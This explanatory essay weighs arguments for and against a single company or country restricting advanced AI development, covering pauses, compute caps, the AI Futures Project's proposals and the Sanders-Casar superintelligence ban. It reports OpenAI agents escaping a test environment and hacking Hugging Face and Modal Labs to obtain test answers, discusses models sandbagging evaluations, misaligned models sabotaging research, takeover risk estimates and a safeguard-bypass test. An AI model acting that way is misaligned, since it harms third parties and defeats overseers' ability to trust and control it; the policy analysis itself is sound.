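# Whether individual states or firms should unilaterally restrict advanced AI development

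## What it means to restrict AI development alone

A company or government restricts AI development unilaterally when it limits AI work under its own control without a matching commitment from its rivals. For example, a laboratory might stop training new models while its competitors continue, or a country might forbid such training while other countries allow it. People who think advanced AI is dangerous disagree about whether anyone should do this. Some think one actor should go first, others think acting alone achieves nothing or does harm, and others would accept limits only if their rivals did too.

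A promise to restrict development if named others do so is a conditional commitment, which readers of company statements can easily mistake for a restriction. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, came close to making such a promise in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. It wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it, but it remains free to continue until then.

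Not every safety measure that a company adopts by itself restricts development, either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. These inspectors can find out whether a company keeps to a limit, but they do not set the limit.

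### Models, computing power and self-improvement

An advanced AI model is a very large collection of numbers, which computers adjust during training until the model performs well. The first stage of training, pre-training, uses enormous quantities of text and other data. Later stages turn the result into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks by itself. All of this takes computing power, or compute, which requires specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Developers also need compute to run experiments and serve customers, so a company that stops training still has plenty of use for its chips.

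A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. In December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind and make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading companies also have stronger models they have not released, so a ranking of public models is incomplete.

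Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which can then do the same. Whether it has begun depends partly on how the term is defined. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June that "we are not there yet". In September, Amodei used the term for AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, which he said had started across the industry.

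Anthropic's figures suggest which parts of the work AI had taken over by mid-2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude has to make a small training program run faster. Its average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude did less well at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and its best model proposed a better step in 64% of them. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged the suggestions. People still chose the direction, but they could get much more done. If AI takes over that choice too, Anthropic expects progress to depend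 on the supply of compute and how efficiently developers use it.

The idea of a pause dates back at least to 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months, but it became urgent in the summer of 2026. AI was by then doing much of the work of AI research, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had left a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the test's solutions. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. The immediate damage was limited. Five days before OpenAI's disclosure, Hugging Face had reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that some internal datasets and several credentials had been accessed without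 authorisation, that it had found no tampering with public models, and that it had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI deactivated the most capable model involved, an internal prototype, and withdrew it from research use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training. Amodei, the head of a competing laboratory, was worried because the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that a more capable group with the same disposition might within six to twelve months be able to seize computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is contestable, but he thought the same could happen at his own laboratory. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had by then signed a letter asking for the means to slow down, and on September 12 the four biggest laboratories endorsed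 a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

### Companies, states and countries

A company can act fastest because it controls its own training runs and needs no legislature's consent. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, adds that a company can define a pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than finding a definition that fits every laboratory. In the most recent example, Lotz (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. The weakness of such a step is that it binds nobody else and the executives who took it can reverse it.

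A state or province inside a federation can bind several companies at once. So far, the best-known American examples require much less than a limit on development. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that neither law required OpenAI to disclose what happened in July. The national government may also override a state's laws.

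A country, or a bloc such as the European Union, has more tools than a firm, since it can license data centres, control chip exports and punish evasion. After the July incident, a Democrat and a Republican in the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. It would create the ability to restrict AI but would not itself impose a restriction.

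The effect of a government's restriction depends largely on whom it binds. A location rule binds anyone who develops AI inside a territory, so a developer can try to escape it by moving the work elsewhere. A market-access rule binds anyone who sells or offers AI in a territory, wherever it was developed, so moving the work does not avoid it. However, the rule may not cover a company that keeps a model for internal research, because that company is not selling or offering it.

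Whether a restriction is unilateral also depends on whether the actor is a company or a country. If the United States limited training by every company on its soil, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be restrained jointly, since each could count on the others being under the same law. The American government would still be acting unilaterally, because Chinese developers would not have agreed to any limits. Whether a single company can survive a pause therefore does not settle whether a country should impose one.

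### What a restriction stops and what it leaves free

The mildest restriction is to hold back a release. Customers and attackers do not get the model, but the company can still use it to build the next one. In March 2026, for example, before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with the model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy commentator Dave Kasten as noting that Mythos was in use inside Anthropic for about a month before the US government knew of it.

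A stricter rule would make a company wait before using a new model for its own research. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed a version of this in June 2026, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced. Under Howard's rule, the laboratory with the top-ranked model must not use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else may. Howard does not favour a slowdown, but argued that a leading laboratory that claims to want one should accept the rule. Howard says the frontier would then stand still by definition. That does not seem to follow, because rivals with access to the best model could use it to overtake the leader, which would move the frontier, and the leader could keep improving its models with older tools. The rule would remove the leader's private advantage more reliably than it would slow the field.

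A state can restrict AI development by limiting the supply of computing power. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes capping the gigawatts of new data-centre capacity, on the grounds that recursive self-improvement needs a great deal of computing power. The United States and China would agree to the cap together, but either country could in principle cap its own construction alone. Developers could still use existing data centres as they like and look for training methods that get more out of each chip.

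A cap on capability would ban models above a set level of ability and leave the rest unrestricted. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it, so participants in the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises used computing power as a stand-in. Governments would ban models that took more of it to train than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, objected that companies would exploit this definition, for instance by building models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers) and using them more efficiently. Amodei's term "pacing" means a looser restriction, a limit on the speed of improvement. Companies keep training, but they take the time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

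A pause stops the training of frontier models for a time. Irving describes a narrow form, which covers only large training runs, and a wide form, which also covers small-scale research aimed at new capabilities. Under the narrow form, a company can discover better methods during the pause and apply them all at once when it ends. Under either form, the company can keep selling its existing models, and Irving would move the idle staff to product work and to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Pauses also differ in timing. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes a simple pause, six months starting now, from a surgical pause, which a developer saves for the moment just before AI becomes dangerous. The surgical pause uses up the developer's lead, the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. If the nearest rival is two years behind, the leader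 can stop for almost two years and still be ahead. One leading laboratory could do this without anybody's agreement, but it would have to know how long its lead was and recognise the right moment to stop, both of which are difficult.

One of the most severe restrictions is a ban on a whole class of AI system. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public supported it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Even such a ban would still allow much AI development. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, exempts narrow systems such as image recognition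 for diagnosing cancer. A country acting alone could enact the ban within its own territory, while a company could only stop its own work.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard argument against restricting AI alone is modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other's choice. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out a version for AI in order to criticise it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of each player's payoffs matters, not their size.

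| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, so game theorists call it A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

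Some of this fits the AI case well. A race can occur even when nobody wants one, so we can infer little from a company's racing about whether its leaders would prefer slower development. The table also explains why AI companies and their staff have repeatedly said in 2026 that they want a slowdown but cannot begin it by themselves. A party that restrains itself alone earns 0, the worst result in the table.

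But the conclusion depends on the order of the payoffs, and anyone who applies the table to AI has to defend that order, above all the assumption that each side prefers to race whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 4, while joint restraint is worth 3. The usual justification is that whoever builds AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, because rivals may steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres, and the winner may lose control of the system. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They also lower the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1, because they think a race is far more dangerous than its advocates admit.

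Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that, with those numbers, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true in the strict sense, since a player whose rival holds back now does equally well either way. But racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The revised payoffs remove the incentive to exploit a cautious rival, but they don't protect a player who holds back while the other side races. To address that risk, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on a further claim, that an actor who refrains makes its rivals less likely to race. They decline to say what an actor should do about a rival who is certain to race regardless, and they consider that certainty unrealistic.

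When the rival races, racing is better than lone restraint only if losing to the rival is worse than adding to the danger. Roussel and colleagues point out that an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm the developer and its rival alike. If that harm is great enough, and a second racer makes it more likely, a state can do better by stopping even while the other continues. The payoffs of 2 and 0 would then swap, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

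The table also has only two players, though the contest includes several American companies and their Chinese competitors, and it gives each player a single all-or-nothing choice. Real actors can adopt a partial restriction, watch what the others do and change course. Irving's preferred plan depends on this flexibility. A company would pause training first and resume if others did not pause in response. It would risk some months of its lead, whereas a player in the table risks everything on one move. Irving concedes that executives would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals were responding, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

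## The case for one country or company acting first

People who want one country or company to act first disagree about what it should do if its rivals keep going. Some think that no company or government has the right to create certain dangers, and that it should stop whatever others do. Others think, for strategic reasons, that an actor with a lead can slow down for a while without falling behind, and may even protect its lead by doing so, but they would let it speed up again if a rival came too close.

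### Answering for one's own risk

The moral argument rests on the premise that anyone who exposes other people to a grave danger without their consent is responsible for it, even if someone else is creating a similar danger. On this view, a laboratory that believes its next model has a serious chance of escaping control and killing a great many people should not build it, even if a competitor is about to build a similar one. A government that could stop the laboratory but does not would share the blame.

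Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made this case in September 2026 when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Sanders as saying that the heads of the big AI companies admit their technology is escaping their control, so society would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. The announcement also cites the companies' own promises. Meta had said that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if they could no longer operate their systems safely. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay new models in similar circumstances, in a policy that it rewrote in February 2026. As the senator's office quotes them, none of these promises depends on what competitors do.

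Some people who build these systems agree. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could be wonderful or terrible and that nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally, thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Both endorsed a bill that would bind American laboratories before any other country had agreed to restrictions.

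In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams challenged a version of the familiar argument against acting alone, "if we don't, someone else will". He imagined George, a chemist who badly needs work and opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague offers to get George a job in a laboratory that researches these weapons, and points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will push the research along faster. If only the outcome counts, George should accept. Williams objected that this makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what George does, and leaves no room for convictions that George has built a life around.

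Even someone who thinks Williams was wrong should hesitate to excuse AI development on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. George would fill a post that exists whether or not he takes it, and by working without enthusiasm he would reduce the amount of weapons research. A frontier laboratory works alongside its rivals rather than in place of one, and it gives them another competitor to outrun and more ideas to copy.

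One laboratory can reduce the risk of catastrophe by stopping, even if the others carry on. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three laboratories each run an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27%, and it falls to 19% if one laboratory stops. The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is stronger if the danger comes from whichever system first crosses some threshold of ability. One laboratory's withdrawal might then change only who crosses the threshold and when, so its value would depend on how long the delay was and how careful the successor was.

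The moral argument is harder to apply to a government. A company that stops at least no longer adds to the danger. A state also owes its citizens protection from other people's AI, and if stopping its own laboratories left the country defenceless against a foreign system, it would have neglected one duty to meet another. So anyone who wants a country to go first needs to address what its rivals would do in the meantime.

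### Spending part of a lead

The strategic case mostly concerns the United States and China. The fullest version is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group proposes that the United States use some of its lead to gain time for safety work. It estimates the raw American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again.

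A unilateral pause works only if the extra months make AI safer, and if the government can see how close China is and restart the work in time. A single company also has a much smaller lead than a country. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, observe that laboratories trade places on the leaderboards from month to month. A lead of a few weeks doesn't give a company time for a year of safety research.

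Deciding when to slow down is also difficult. The AI Futures Project thinks a month of delay is most valuable late in the process, when moving too fast is most dangerous and more capable models can help with safety research. That is a reason to save the lead for later. But a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may not agree that the moment has come until AI has passed more dangerous milestones. The group is confident that the United States should slow down sharply at about the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think slowing down sharply now would be clearly good on balance and others think it would be neutral or weakly good, but all of them favour trying out moderate limits immediately.

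Law professors Arbel and Tokson give a different reason why a leader can safely slow down, which is that there is not much to win. They argue that military AI, unlike a race, has no end point because capabilities keep accumulating, and that weapons technology has always spread to other states able to build it. The only lasting victory would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission, and they doubt that Americans who talk about winning have this in mind. They also consider the economic prize modest, because customers switch between models based on price and convenience. In the prisoner's dilemma, their argument lowers the payoff for racing while the other side holds back.

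Arbel and Tokson do consider one way a lead might last. If AI recursively improves itself at an accelerating rate, whoever starts first could pull ahead permanently. They doubt this will happen, since returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. They wrote in May. By November, according to Reason, the evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. That is far from runaway improvement, and bottlenecks could still appear later, but it is harder to assume that a six-month lead will always be worth the same. If progress compounds, six months becomes a wider gap in capability, which is harder to give up but also more useful to a leader that needs time to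 keep its systems under control.

Arbel and Tokson want the United States to lead by offering safer and more reliable AI, with governments weighing its costs and benefits as they do for drugs and cars. They expect development to continue and do not ask the United States to stop. Their argument supports a unilateral slowdown much better than it supports a ban.

### Slowing the developers who copy

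Another argument is that a leader's pause would also slow its followers, if they get much of their progress from the leader. The AI Futures Project says that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and use algorithms that American laboratories discovered. If American development slowed, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and fewer new algorithms to adopt.

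Arbel and Tokson supply most of the evidence that AI developers build on their rivals' work. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. The Chinese company DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's openly released Llama, and its V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used to distill its models.

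Arbel and Tokson rely most on a case in which the leader tried to keep its method secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had speculated for some time that extra computation at this stage would help. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked and invest in it with confidence. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Followers can thus skip the failed experiments that the first developer paid for.

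This is good evidence that followers learn from leaders, but weaker evidence for a pause in development. DeepSeek could learn from o1 because OpenAI released it, and OpenAI could have kept the model inside the company while continuing to improve it. Distillation likewise requires access to a model's outputs. These cases support a halt in training only if methods leak out of laboratories even when models don't, through departing staff or espionage. Arbel and Tokson believe this happens too, but the examples they can document are mostly of things that companies published or sold.

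In some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Their leads rest on factories, capital and manufacturing skill, which rivals cannot acquire by copying information. AI depends on these advantages as well as on ideas that followers can copy. A pause by the leader would deprive followers of new ideas, but it would not stop a well-funded rival from building data centres and running its own experiments.

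### Keeping the result out of rivals' hands

Racing is a poor way to stay ahead if a rival can steal the resulting models. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state's intelligence services. If one of them trained a superhuman model next year, China might have a copy very soon after. The American company would then have taken the risks of building it in a hurry and kept little of the advantage. Slowing capabilities work while rushing to improve security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead at the level of capability where a lead matters most.

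Arbel and Tokson make the same point by comparing AI models with nuclear secrets. Governments keep nuclear secrets in classified facilities, but AI models are stored in networked data centres owned by private companies, and pressure to move fast leaves less time to protect them. They cite at least one known breach, in which intruders took proprietary data from a major AI company, and suspect that others have gone unnoticed.

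Unlike the appeal to responsibility, this argument should persuade people who care only about beating China. However, it depends on companies using the time to improve security. A pause alone leaves existing models as easy to steal as before, and moving idle researchers to product work does not make a company more secure. The argument therefore supports a pause with security requirements, and only until security is good enough.

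### Practice for a later agreement

The employees who signed the summer's open letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could begin at home. It can choose auditors for American companies without consulting China, whereas an international arrangement would require the two governments to agree on which inspectors to admit and what they could see. A country that has tried limits on its own companies knows which rules they evade and how much access inspectors need. The precedent also makes the next limit easier to impose.

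The group hopes that China might adopt similar rules because it also wants development to be safe. The two countries would then be under comparable restrictions without having signed anything, and could formalize them in an agreement later. Arbel and Tokson's account of the race gives this some support. They describe a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, so that belief in a race helps to create one. If so, visible restraint by one country might reduce the other's alarm. But Beijing might instead see that restraint as a temporary difficulty to exploit, and the theory doesn't predict which interpretation it would choose.

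Regulators would learn from domestic rules how to define and measure a limit, but much less about how to catch another government breaking it. Inspectors inside an American company can rely on the courts, whistleblowers and the company's fear of prosecution. Under an international agreement, they would face a state that controls the building, the police and the hardware supply. The AI Futures Project expects verification of such an agreement to require devices that monitor the data centre's network and some way of finding computing power that a government has hidden.

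### The AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States

The group spent about a week working out what a domestic slowdown might look like, and calls the result tentative. It offers four options. It would introduce them mostly in order of difficulty, and would choose only one of the middle two. It assumes that the federal government enforces them, although it thinks a state government or an agreement between companies might be enough for some.

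The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep to themselves. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their computing power only for inference (running finished models) for outside customers. Any leftover compute would stand idle, so nobody could train frontier models, and inspectors would have to check for only one permitted use. Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause, for example by generating training data, and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. A more serious defect is that a strict version leaves no computing power for safety research, which the pause was supposed to give the leader time to do. The AI Futures Project, which regards the pause as a stopgap, would like to allow safety work but admits that this complicates the rule, because inspectors would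 have to distinguish it from work on capabilities.

The second option would let companies continue training with a small share of their compute. They would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the access of a trusted employee would check that the customers were real. To prevent outside firms from using a model to produce training data and passing it back to the developer, companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on their customers' data. The group thinks that if penalties were harsh enough, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify compliance with all these rules.

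Requiring publication is a clever way to avoid having auditors decide what counts as safety research. A company that used the 25% to improve its products would fund the work alone and share the results with every competitor, so it would have little reason to try. But researchers who must publish their code may avoid testing the company's real production systems for fear of revealing how they work, which would make their findings less useful. The group would begin with a minimum of about 5%, allow approved redactions, and raise the figure once the arrangement was producing safety research without advancing capabilities too much. The group assumes that even then the published work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, and foreign developers could read it. A company that must sell most of its computing power to outsiders would also need many customers, any of whom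 might be distilling its models.

The government would check whether the shares were working by measuring the capabilities of internal models, perhaps with a combined benchmark such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and would adjust the minimums accordingly. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training a model further on research tasks, to bring out hidden abilities, and by using AI to search the company's records for signs of cheating.

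The third option limits the tools used in AI research instead of the computing power. Companies could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This resembles Jeremy Howard's proposal that the leading laboratory should not use its own best model for frontier research. But this rule would bind every American company, so no domestic rival could overtake the leader by using that model. The public would usually get a new model before its developer could use it for AI research. The delay would also postpone when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims.

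The rule could also appeal to people who disagree about recursive self-improvement, because it would slow research only as much as the newest models would have sped it up. Companies would lose little if AI adds little to research, and the rule would slow progress most when progress is most dangerous. Its main weakness is enforcement, because auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research, and much ordinary programming at an AI company could serve either research or products. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be sensible, but each would give companies another way to mislabel research.

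Both of these middle options slow development whether or not it is dangerous at the time. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit the danger directly. Under its fourth option, several independent organisations with employee-level access would estimate the risk each company's work would pose over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a ceiling. A company could then earn permission to move faster by choosing a safer design, monitoring its models more closely, or withdrawing one that had misbehaved.

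To illustrate this, the group imagines assessors who believe that, at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. These assessors think the risk ceiling could lower that chance to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group calculates that this averages roughly 1% a month. It gives the figures "for the sake of example" and stresses its uncertainty about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. The figures are the group's judgements, and neither the 75% nor the 40% is based on experiments or historical data.

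The monthly ceiling is also less of a safeguard than it looks. If each of three companies runs an independent 1% risk every month, the total risk is about 42% over eighteen months. If a successful slowdown stretches the same process to thirty months, as it might, the total rises to about 60%. A slower pace therefore needs a lower monthly ceiling, or the extra time will increase the total risk.

The group acknowledges that its figure is high, noting that the American aviation regulator requires the chance of a catastrophic failure to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. It defends the ceiling as the best that one country might manage while others race. The moral and strategic arguments lead to different conclusions here. Someone who thinks a laboratory must answer for the danger it creates is unlikely to accept a 40% chance of takeover because China might otherwise have run a similar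 risk, but someone who judges by results may accept it if the alternative really is 75%.

This fourth option depends entirely on the assessors. Companies would press them for low estimates, and there may not be enough competent ones. The risk reports that companies already permit do not quantify the danger. A hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked, because bias in an expert's judgement is hard to prove, whereas anyone with access can check a share of computing power. The ceiling also gives companies little reason to do alignment research that will produce results only years later, and a near-term estimate does not easily capture the chance that a rival will steal or distil a model. The group still prefers this option if a government can carry it out well, but that is a demanding condition for a system that may have to work within a year or two.

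### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar propose something much blunter. Their bill, announced on September 3, 2026 and introduced on September 23, would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

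Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the senator's office compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the office calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the forced dissolution of a company.

The bill's domestic ban and pause would apply whether or not other countries signed an agreement. The bill would also make it American policy to pursue agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls, and the new department would work with the State Department on this. Casar has compared these efforts to the agreements of the Cold War. He acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. He replied, according to Roll Call, that letting companies make voluntary commitments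 based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair reply to a company that wants to regulate itself, but not to someone who would accept binding rules and is worried about China. The AI Futures Project at least says when it would let American companies speed up again, whereas the end of this pause depends on how quickly the federal government can staff the new department.

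It is hard to tell exactly what the bill bans because descriptions of it differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or which someone could easily modify to that level. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. Press accounts of the bill introduced three weeks later describe a higher threshold. Stan describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and the Associated Press describes one that exceeds human cognitive ability. In an interview clip, Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, the congressman instead describes AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off.

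These definitions would cover different systems. A system that only matches humans across many domains is closer to what most people call AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the "match or exceed" definition might have outlawed Astra, while Casar's would have allowed it as long as OpenAI could still switch it off.

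Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, sees a larger problem in what the bill prohibits besides superintelligence itself. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy, even internally, a system with a single "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they told the public that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories have already built. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

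The objection looks sound as a reading of the text. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of the summer suggest that their models had at least these two characteristics. Roll Call also lists the capacity to deceive humans, which could cover many chatbots. The prohibition extends to possession, so it might even apply to someone who had downloaded an open-weight model to a home computer.

A law can spare most AI and still ban every frontier model, so Casar's statement that the bill would not pause all AI systems does not answer the objection. The sponsors could give a better reply based on their own announcement. It gives the new department the job of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, which makes sense only if some systems already have them. The sponsors could argue that the bill covers existing models because they are already dangerous, as the July break-in showed, and that companies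 could keep these models once they had removed the dangerous capabilities. This position is coherent, but it calls for restricting the AI of 2026, which is a much larger demand than banning a future superintelligence. Developers also may not know how to remove a model's ability to do AI research without ruining it for other programming.

The Associated Press reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, declined to endorse the ban, and its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, asked for a more measured approach. If the bill doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce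 it.

Sanders and Casar may start with a narrower bill. In an interview released on November 11, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had proposed a temporary ban on recursive AI in September as part of a separate plan, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). A narrower bill would avoid a fight over chatbots that deceive people, but its sponsors would still have to define what they were banning. The Sanders and Casar bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, according to Schlangen. A ban using Anthropic's strict June definition might not have required any laboratory to change what it was doing then,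 while one using Amodei's looser September definition would cover work under way at every leading laboratory.

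## The case against acting alone

Opponents of unilateral restrictions make three objections that people often treat as one: a single actor's restraint is too small to matter, it moves the work elsewhere, and it does harm. The objections depend on different facts, and accepting one can weaken another. If all the work moves abroad, for instance, the restriction has not done harm by delaying new medicines.

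Even some people who want slower development think a single actor cannot bring it about. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he said voluntary action by one company would not be enough. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) observes that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months. The objection assumes that if one company stopped, its rivals would still reach the same capability at nearly the same date. If so, the pause would achieve nothing, though it would mostly hurt the company that paused.

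Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that a pause would move the work elsewhere. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to train models on computers abroad, and the least cautious researchers to join employers in countries without a pause, with encouragement from those countries' governments. This could happen only if people and computing power could get beyond the rule's reach, and it would be dangerous only if developers there were less careful. The objection applies mainly to laws, because a company that stops its own training forces nobody to leave, although impatient researchers may resign.

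The claim that restraint does harm is more serious because it could be true even if the restriction slowed the whole field. It covers several harms, each with its own reply.

### A less careful developer takes the lead

If a careful developer stops building advanced AI, it leaves the most capable systems to developers who may be less careful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, makes this case about Chinese laboratories. As of 2025, only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers also often release their models' weights,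 which lets anyone who downloads a model remove its safeguards.

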